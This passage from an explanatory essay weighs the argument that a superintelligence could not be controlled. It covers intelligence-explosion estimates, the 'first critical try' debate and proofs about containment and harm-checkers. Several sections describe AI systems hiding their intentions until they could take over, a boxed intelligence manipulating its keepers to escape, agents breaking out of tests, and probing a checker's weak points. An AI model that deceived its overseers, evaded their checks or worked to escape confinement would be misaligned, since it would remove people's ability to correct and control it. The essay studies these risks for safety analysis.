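Davidson and his co-authors also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. Six years is much longer than 17 months, and the result depends on full automation of software research, which hard tasks might prevent. The simulation mainly shows that self-improvement could still run away if r in software were slightly below 1.

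These studies are not fully independent, because their authors and assumptions overlap. Tom Davidson co-wrote the Forethought report, the paper by Chan and colleagues, and the economic model. Basil Halperin worked on the economic model and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill also co-wrote. Nearly all of this work starts from Jones's equation, which economists have tested against growth rates of a few percent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion.

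### The time each round takes

A large training run can now take three months or more, but in Jones's equation every improvement speeds up further research immediately. Ord shows that leaving out this delay makes a true mathematical singularity look much easier to reach than it is.

If the generation time is fixed, capability cannot reach infinity by any given date, because only a limited number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose the gain in each round is the square of the capability at the start of it. Capability would then grow extremely fast but remain finite at every date, whereas with instant feedback it would reach infinity on a definite date.

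A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the rounds take one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit in a finite time. Even a fixed improvement per round is then enough, because infinitely many equal improvements add up without limit.

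In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how self-improvement could run away. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI systems take over the research behind the doublings. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Continued without end, these times add up to four years, so in the model both computing speed and the amount of AI labour become infinite at the end of year 4.

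Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because people have to build and test the new machines. The first four doublings happen as before, and the later ones take three months each.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Date with no minimum time | Date with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | Year 3 | Year 3 |
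| 4 | 16 times | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 8 | 256 times | Year 3.984 | Year 4.75 |
| 12 | 4,096 times | Year 3.999 | Year 5.75 |

With the three-month minimum, growth settles at four doublings a year, or sixteenfold annually. Growth is exponential again, so there is no singularity, but progress is eight times as fast as at the start, when each doubling took two years. This is still an intelligence explosion, and the first premise doesn't require a singularity.

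Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But improving the method for the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. The fast improvements affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if the other parts stay the same.

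Ord thinks it plausible that progress will be exponential while people do the research, and that its growth rate will then rise as machines take over and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, growth will be exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it will level off near some limit. On this account, runaway growth is a temporary phase between two periods of exponential growth. How dangerous it is depends on the later growth rate and on how far capability can rise before it levels off, and Ord's mathematics does not determine either.

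The same analysis shows that a runaway is hard to recognise from the data. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, progress would be accelerating, but the pattern could continue for ever without capability becoming infinite on any date. Conversely, feedback that is weak now could become strong later. Ord concludes that a measurement over a limited period is evidence about an explosion but cannot confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

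### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad had raised most of these difficulties before the recent estimates appeared. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, that physical limits end every period of rapid growth, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. He also holds that runaway self-improvement is an extraordinary claim and so needs strong evidence.

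The history of computer chips is a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. By the 2010s, it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling every two years or so as in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. If chips could have done their own research and a better chip had meant proportionally more researchers, progress would have accelerated even as ideas got harder to find, because that ratio is far above one.

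This reply is limited because the chip figures measure effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as labour, and Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour increases. The calculation does show that evidence that ideas are getting harder to find cannot by itself refute the premise. β already accounts for this, and the dispute is about whether λ is larger than β.

Thorstad's point about computing power and performance depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has come with roughly steady gains in Elo, the scale used to rate players' strength. Elo is logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Ord argues that neither scale is obviously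 the right one.

Because of this ambiguity, confident believers also cannot treat an exponential curve on some benchmark as proof that intelligence is exploding. A better test is how much additional research a more capable system gets done. Cunningham and colleagues use this test and note that the strength of the feedback is the same whichever scale they use for capability.

Chan and colleagues agree that physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but they say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Thorstad is right that growth will end, but if the limits are far off, it may end too late to matter for the argument about control. Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation, and the evidence on experiments is mixed.

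Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is also still largely justified. All three central estimates are above 1, but two have intervals that reach well below it, so they are a reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously but not to expect one with confidence. His main target, however, was the claim that AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. A tenfold acceleration that lasted only three years would still compress 30 years of progress into three, and it would not require anything like that much growth in intelligence.

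### Has it started?

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that its own system, Claude, carries out with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an outside check. The company also examined the pace of its progress and found no sustained twofold acceleration.

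The two findings are compatible. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about a third faster. The share of automated work can therefore rise steeply before the pace changes much, and the largest effects come as that share nears 100%. On the same simple assumption, going from nothing to 10% would add about 11% to the speed, while going from 80% to 90% would double it.

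Other measures of productivity are higher but harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though that does not amount to eight times as much progress. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the benefit of AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. The equivalent figure in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview is about four times. Cunningham and colleagues trust the upward trend more than the values.

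AI systems are also better at some parts of research than at others. They generally do better on well-defined optimisation problems than people given eight to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging. One automated system produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main programme.

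Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a harder test. They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be unusually strict judges of work on their own questions. Even so, the test suggests that engineering is no longer the main obstacle and that agents still lack a good deal of scientific judgement. If judgement proves slow to automate, the need for humans to supply it would limit the speed of the whole process.

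By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extending this trend suggests that AI systems will be able to carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative, and success on test tasks doesn't always carry over to real work.

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, and they test for a weaker condition, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Under this condition, AI systems alone are enough to speed up AI progress, without more human researchers or computing power. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for a software-driven explosion.

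The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The efficiency of AI software has recently tripled about every year, and research effort has tripled too, so r is about 1. A tripling of efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort again, which requires each point to make AI research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. At that rate, seven points do not quite double research effort. Progress continues at its present pace because companies keep adding staff and chips.

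The result fits Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold acceleration, but the margin is uncertain. Published estimates of software efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate were right and nothing else changed, r would be about 2, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be past it. If research effort were underestimated, r would be lower and the threshold higher, because the same progress would have taken more work. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calibration as very rough. They also find that the productivity gain per point has been increasing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

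Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, compared with the rest of their research budgets. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, but a rise from 0.5% to 50% would mean that research effort has been growing much faster than they assumed, and that r may be lower than 1.

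## Would there be only one chance to get it right?

The second premise of the uncontrollability argument is that people cannot recover from a serious mistake. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by dividing AI development into two periods, Before and After. In the first, no AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, a superintelligence could kill everyone if it tried, so it must never try. Developers can learn from failures only during the first period, and what they learn has to work on the first try once the second begins.

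*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties this "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage and could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

If there were only one chance, developers couldn't correct a failed first try, but that try could still succeed. A developer with a reliable method would therefore have little to fear from this. How much it matters depends on how likely the methods are to fail, which depends on how much developers can learn beforehand.

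### What a safe test leaves out

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect tests on weaker systems to mislead. A test is safe only if people would survive a failure, so the tested system must have no realistic chance of overpowering them. A system that could take over has an option that the tested system lacked. Suppose you make your co-worker Bob mock dictator of your town to find out whether he could be trusted as a real one. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with an army.

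Developers could try to avoid this problem by tricking a system into believing it had a real opportunity, or by examining its internal workings and predicting what it would do with one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the system thinks, which nobody will have tested under the real conditions. By then the system may also have become much more intelligent, or built successors that work differently from anything the developers studied.

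A change of conditions doesn't always matter, though. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher's critique of the book, points out that a machine from America usually works in Australia. The objection is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a particular change, in which a system gains the chance to take over. A system with hidden aims would be waiting for that chance, which would make no difference to a system without such aims. Their argument is therefore mainly about systems that already have the wrong goals, and it is much weaker if developers can usually give a system the right ones.

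### Probes and fortifications

Yudkowsky has since extended the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, mostly with examples from engineering and war. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982, about six years after it landed, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections, and NASA never regained contact. AI developers likewise plan to retrain or shut down a system that misbehaves, but the plan fails if the fault affects their ability to do so.

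NASA lost contact with a later probe, the $813 million Mars Observer, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but Yudkowsky argues that no test on Earth would have exactly reproduced those 11 months. In a review of the book, Adler similarly writes that until a craft enters the Martian atmosphere, its engineers have only approximated the conditions.

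Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 to answer people who say that AI will offer many chances to get it right because it develops step by step. The French army fought many separate engagements, and losing one soldier did not mean losing the country. The German army also crossed the border one battalion at a time. But French planners had expected an advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, long enough to bring up troops. The Germans got through too quickly for that, and France could not rebuild its fortifications between one battalion and the next.

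These examples show that careful people can fail at a first attempt, and that a project can be lost even if most errors along the way can be fixed. They don't show how often this happens. The non-review objects that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked and the ships that returned safely. Viking 1 itself worked for six years. Yudkowsky thinks NASA succeeded as often as it did because it understood its machines, whereas he compares AI developers to medieval alchemists. If he is right, the record of space probes is too optimistic a guide to AI. But AI developers release one system after another to hundreds of millions of users, whereas NASA could not send a long series of slightly simpler Mars Observers first.

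### The case for many chances

Whether those earlier systems are useful practice depends partly on how capability grows. In a continuous takeoff, AI passes through the levels between roughly human ability and far beyond it, whereas in an abrupt takeoff it makes that jump in very few steps, so nobody gets to study the systems in between. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, traces the book's basic story to blogs and papers written mostly between 2005 and 2008. In that story, a superintelligence's values become warped beyond recognition while it rapidly improves itself.

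The non-review, written by an alignment researcher, argues that the evidence favours continuous growth. Capabilities have grown exponentially but without a sudden break, and AI systems overtake people at different skills at different times. In computer security, for example, AI might first match a top human expert, then a top team of hackers, and then the most capable states. Meanwhile, people would use AI to strengthen their defences and to study how to control the next systems.

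On this view, failures would become more serious long before one of them could kill everyone, with many possible accidents between a leak of private data and the end of humanity. The researcher finds it highly unlikely that AI systems would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher also doesn't expect an alignment method to work one day and fail completely after one more short training run, as in a story by Yudkowsky and Soares. If people did lose control, it would be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

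The two sides disagree less than the quarrel suggests. According to a commenter on *Irretrievability*, several critics, including Carlsmith and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, accept that there is a first critical try but expect to learn from experiments before it. Yudkowsky agrees that earlier probes taught NASA a good deal. He denies only that continuous growth removes the need to apply old lessons to new conditions. The two sides still disagree about how much of what is learned from earlier experiments would carry over to the critical try, and neither has measured it.

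### Would the failures show in time?

Earlier failures give people a second chance only if AI systems show dangerous tendencies before those tendencies become fatal, people apply remedies soon enough, and the remedies keep working on stronger systems.

Patient systems could keep such tendencies hidden. A commenter on the non-review imagines AI systems that can reliably hide their intentions at one level of ability but could take over only at a much higher one. Developers would then catch and study only systems below the first level, and would have to apply what they learned to far more capable systems that could take over. The systems they caught would also be bad at deception, and may differ in important ways from those that are good at it.

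This kind of patience makes the most sense for a system that cares little whether it or a successor takes over. A system that wants its own goals fulfilled and expects its developer to replace it might attempt a takeover even with a 10% chance of success, which would give people a warning. The amount of warning may therefore depend on whether successive AI systems have compatible goals. The researcher doubts that an early model would identify with later ones and wait for them to take over, but agrees that the possibility needs study.

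It is harder to establish that remedies will keep working. A method's success on ten generations of systems is good evidence that it will work on the eleventh, unless the eleventh is the first that could overpower its makers. To show that this difference outweighs the earlier successes, Yudkowsky and Soares would need evidence that systems which behave well when weak often turn on people once they have the opportunity. Researchers could look for smaller versions of this pattern, in which a system behaves well until it believes it can cheat unnoticed.

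The optimists would need to show that present methods at least work on present systems. One of the book's defenders in the same discussion asks for models that almost never lie in their reasoning, delete whole codebases or improperly refuse requests. The defender would instead accept a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a language model far weaker than today's. Another participant warns that falling failure rates will seem like progress to anyone trying to drive them to zero. The lower rates would be misleading if training had removed only the failures people can detect.

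Yudkowsky does not demand certainty that a system is safe. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept a powerful system that did some crucial piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because it is still unclear what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

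The last two years give some support to both sides. People have noticed AI failures without needing a catastrophe, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in July 2026. But in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated several of these failures, including the precise nature of the hacking incidents. Learning from failures after they happen is enough only as long as people can survive them.

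### Continuous growth at ten times the speed

Continuous growth can still be very fast. Suppose a developer releases a better system every six months and a board reviews its safeguards every quarter, so the board meets twice for each new system. At ten times today's pace, a new system would arrive about every 18 days, and the board would have five to consider at each meeting, equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. To still meet twice for each system, the board would have to meet about every nine days. People would get the same number of warnings but have a tenth of the time to act on each.

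In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In this scenario, the United States drops the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

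If human thought sped up as well, the same history would happen faster. The danger arises because people and their institutions mostly would not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology had advanced at its historical pace but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Safeguards grow too

A faster pace of AI progress is less dangerous if safeguards improve just as fast. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the relationship as a capability–control gap:

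G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the power of AI systems to affect the world at time t. C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap between the two, G, widens whenever capability grows faster than control. A widening gap doesn't by itself show that control has become inadequate, since the safeguards may have capacity to spare. A constant gap may also already be unsafe. Nobody can calculate G at present because neither quantity has an agreed scale.

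A made-up example shows why the growth rates of both AI capability and safeguards matter. Suppose today's safeguards could cope with systems 16 times as capable as today's. If capability doubles three times a year and the strength of the safeguards doubles twice, the safety margin halves every year and is gone after four years.

| Speed of capability growth | Speed of safeguard improvement | Time until the margin is gone |
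|---|---|---|
| As today | As today | 4 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | About 5 months |
| 10 times | 5 times | About 10 weeks |
| 10 times | 15 times | Never, because the two keep pace |

An intelligence explosion could remain under control if AI sped up the development of safeguards enough. But even slow growth in capability would not be safe if safeguards improved more slowly.

Which of these cases is realistic depends on the kind of safeguards needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most where reasoning and simulation are enough, and least where research requires slow or expensive experiments. Finding flaws in software might therefore become much faster, while people would still need months or years to negotiate treaties and train officials. Developers could hand much of the safety research to AI systems, but Conitzer doubts that people could stay involved in a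 runaway process, even with AI systems trying to help them, because the process might be too fast or too complex.

### Which decisions can wait?

If people managed to align a superintelligence, they might leave their other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for some problems, but they argue that others will arise before it can help, or that the chance to solve them will have passed by then.

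| Decision | Can it wait for aligned superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to manage nanotechnology and technology that alters people's preferences | Mostly | Both will probably arrive late |
| How to govern the settlement of other star systems | Yes, if states first agree to hold off | The delay gives people time to get AI advice |
| How to stop a small group from seizing power with AI | No | Less advanced AI may be enough, and the group would then control the later systems |
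| What rules to set for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Governments are setting precedents now that may last for decades |
| Who will hold office, and what officials will know | No | Elections, appointments and training take years |

They also think that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They could therefore promise in advance that whoever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make that promise. The agreement would have to be binding, which is hard to arrange between rival states.

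These cases extend the second premise beyond what Yudkowsky and Soares need for their argument. A group that seized power with obedient AI systems might be impossible to remove, even if nobody had failed at alignment and no superintelligence yet existed. People might have to avoid several mistakes of this kind within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not conclude that disaster is likely, and they list preparations that would improve the odds. One is to let civil servants use the best AI models for sensitive work, so that governments get good advice at least as soon as everyone else.

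### Losing control without a decisive moment

People could also lose control gradually, without any single serious failure. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which AI systems take over important decisions, people lose influence over events, and eventually they have no realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone doesn't cause this. A government that lets AI systems run its power grid keeps control as long as it can overrule or replace them, but it may lose that ability once no engineer remembers how to run the grid without them.

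Each handover to an AI system could be voluntary and even sensible, because the system is better at the job and rivals are already using one. Requiring formal human approval may not help much. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will find it hard to overrule a superhuman system's assessment that its successor is safe.

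The non-review accepts that AI systems may one day be so deeply integrated into infrastructure that they could cause human extinction if they all turned malicious at once. It expresses the hope that people will have reliable ways to measure and monitor the risks by then. Continuous growth may give them time to develop these methods, but it also makes it hard to say when the situation has become urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI systems doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

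## Is it impossible in principle to control a superior intelligence?

The third premise of the uncontrollability argument is that nobody can contain or restrain a superior intellect from outside. In its strongest form, the premise says this is impossible however careful the keepers are. Vinge supports it with a thought experiment in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asks you to imagine being locked in your house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you. He has little doubt that over years you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Those years are measured in your own time, and five of them take less than three minutes of your masters' time. If a master spends five minutes reading one of your messages, you have more than nine years to prepare the next.

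But the people confining a superior intelligence control its environment and, if it is a computer program, how fast it runs. Chalmers points out that the keepers of a simulated world could slow it down and meanwhile work on other systems in other simulated worlds. This would remove the intelligence's speed advantage, though its keepers would have to wait longer for useful results.

Vinge thought the main difficulty was a "strongly superhuman" mind, one better in kind than a human mind. He calls a human-level mind that only runs very fast "weakly superhuman". He illustrates the difference with a dog, doubting that even a thousand years of living would give it any human insight. This comparison weakens his thought experiment, because it suggests that time to think is not enough by itself. The prisoner can escape only if the house has a way out and the limited data access provides enough information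 to find it.

### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers's leakproof singularity is a stricter kind of confinement. Developers would study AI systems inside a simulated world before deciding whether to give them access to ours. Observing that world lets information out, and what people see affects what they do. If nothing could leak out, nobody could learn anything from the systems. Chalmers concludes that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". "Pointless" is more accurate, since a sealed computer that nobody looks at might be perfectly secure.

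Developers would also have to stop information from leaking in. A system that knew a lot about its observers could work out how to influence the people with the power to let it out. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge Chalmers wanted to withhold. He thinks a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

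The argument shows that a useful system must have some influence on people, but not that the slightest influence lets it escape control. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let a system answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possible messages, far fewer than a single page of text can. Control also depends on whether people can check what they receive. A simple program can check a fully formal mathematical proof step by step, whoever wrote it, but nobody has a comparable test for a plan to reform an economy. People can therefore gain security by asking for less, and what they give up depends on the task.

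### A perfect harm-checker

Alfonseca and colleagues try to prove that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They suppose that people have confined one and want to know whether it is safe to let it act. The ideal tool would be a checker that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm humans. They use the halting problem, a famous result in computer science, to prove that no such checker can exist.

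Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, while one that counts upwards with no instruction to stop does not. Other programs are much harder to predict. If a program searches through all the whole numbers for a counterexample to a conjecture and stops only when it finds one, predicting whether it stops means settling the conjecture.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to its own code and does the opposite. If the answer is "stops", the program runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", it stops, so the procedure is wrong either way. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable.

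The proof about harm then takes six steps:

1. Assume that a perfect harm-checker exists.
2. Choose any computation T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something that definitely harms humans.
4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
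5. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm therefore also reveals whether T stops.
6. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. So there is no perfect harm-checker.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to every property of what programs do, including harm, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same construction, a program that runs an unknown computation first and shows the property only if that computation stops. Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, but it does cover "aligned" behaviour. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that automated checks of such behaviour can never give total guarantees.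 Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because no general test can recognise one.

A more powerful checker would not avoid the problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) discusses machines with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. Even these machines cannot solve their own halting problem. A superintelligence that runs on ordinary computers is subject to the same limit, so it could not build a perfect checker for its successors either.

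### Every program, or one program?

The theorem about harm-checkers is sound, but it applies only to a checker that must work on every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this its main objection. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Similarly, we can fully predict a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends, and engineers reason successfully about much larger programs every day.

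Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that containing it would therefore mean judging every program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program by hand, but people usually have reasons for what they do.

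The answer is logically correct but may understate the work required. In an intelligence explosion, the systems mainly write and run new programs, including their own successors. Engineers would have to keep verifying new programs, or restrict the systems to programs simple enough to verify. Present methods are far from allowing this, because nobody can read a system's learned numbers as a design. These difficulties make the problem extremely hard, but the theorem does not establish them.

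Engineers can also verify the barrier instead of the programs behind it. CSER mentions that researchers have proved an operating system correct. Such a proof can cover every program that runs on the system. If the operating system never lets a program use the network, engineers don't need to predict what the program would do there. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the operating system is a single program that engineers can write with the proof in mind. The proof doesn't cover hardware faults or setup mistakes, and it doesn't show whether the answers that come out through the permitted channel are safe to act on, which is the problem Chalmers described.

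### What would a cautious checker cost?

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. The second condition is very demanding. A checker that blocks everything never lets harm through, but it fails the definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a checker that errs only on the side of caution.

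In the Max Planck Society press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's co-authors, says that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". But a checker could reject any program it had not verified within, say, an hour. It would then always give an answer, and might still be useful if enough good programs passed.

Every rulebook that approves no harmful programs must reject some safe ones, however long the checker has. If T stops, running it for long enough will show this, but no amount of waiting shows that it will never stop. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states that no procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs for ever. A rulebook that approved all the safe programs and no harmful ones could confirm every such case, because HaltHarm is safe only when T never stops.

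Programmers already accept this kind of loss. Many programming languages have rules for combining different types of data, and their compilers reject code that breaks the rules, even if it would have worked. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains that, in return, specific properties become decidable before the program runs.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes building AI by combining parts that developers have already proved safe, in ways that preserve the proof. It also suggests a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The filter works for any system that is certain to finish running, but it takes extra computing power, and the defaults make the system less accurate.

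Their guarantee is harder to keep when a model works as an agent. An agent uses the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end, and a filter that judges one output at a time does not guarantee that the agent's overall conduct is acceptable. Melo and colleagues would force such systems to stop after a limited number of steps. They accept that penalising a system for running longer would reduce its capabilities. Halting makes it possible in principle to check whether a system is aligned, but it does not make the system aligned, so the title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), is easy to misread.

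The theorem is less relevant to real computers because they run for a limited time. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only six internal states that takes more than 10^36,534 steps to stop. If HaltHarm ran that machine first, HaltHarm would count as harmful under the theorem, although no computer could ever reach the harmful action. With a time limit, a checker can in principle run the program in isolation until the limit and see what happens.

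Checking a system on every possible input may be hopeless in practice. Melo and colleagues note that one could check a simple neural network this way, but an input of only 1,000 bits, about as much as a long sentence, can take some 10^301 different values. A test of a system's effects on people would also have to simulate the people. These obstacles suggest that exhaustive checking is infeasible, which is a weaker claim than that checking is impossible in principle. Developers may not need an exhaustive check if they can prove the important properties some other way.

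Alfonseca and colleagues weakened their conclusion over time. The abstract of the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called containment impossible in principle, but the 2021 abstract says this only of "total containment". The later version also allows for approximate solutions, which at best leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", a much weaker claim than "cannot be controlled". Small errors can still add up: if a checker wrongly approves one in a million harmful programs and checks a million of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. A system that looked for the checker's weak points would raise that chance, and if people could not recover from a single failure, even a very low error rate might be too high.

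### Can anyone define harm?

The proof doesn't require a definition of harm, because HaltHarm contains an action that its programmer has already labelled as harmful. A working checker would need a definition, and Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining what it should accept.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) takes a formal definition of alignment from G. Gordon Worley. It says in effect that whenever people find one outcome at least as good as another, the AI system must also find it at least as good. This is precise enough for a proof, but it assumes that people as a whole rank outcomes consistently, and Worley warns that they may not. For example, a vaccination programme might save a million lives and cause a few deaths. A checker that forbids every action that leads to a death would forbid the programme, and one that weighs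 the deaths against the lives saved needs someone to decide how to weigh them.

Limits on what a system can reach are much easier to define than general harmlessness. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a program to send nothing over a network, write only to one folder or stop after an hour. Containment, in the sense of a barrier, is therefore a better target for proof. But it protects people only from what the system does itself, not from what they do with its answers, so a system that obeys all these limits can still cause harm by giving ruinous advice.

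### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, bases his case on more than computability. He complains that researchers work on controlling AI without having shown that control is possible. He concentrates on the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that improves itself repeatedly, and demands complete certainty because he thinks partial safety is not enough when human existence is at stake.

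Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good. He argues that no version offers both complete safety and complete control, since literal obedience is dangerous and a car that decides what is best for its passengers takes control away from them.

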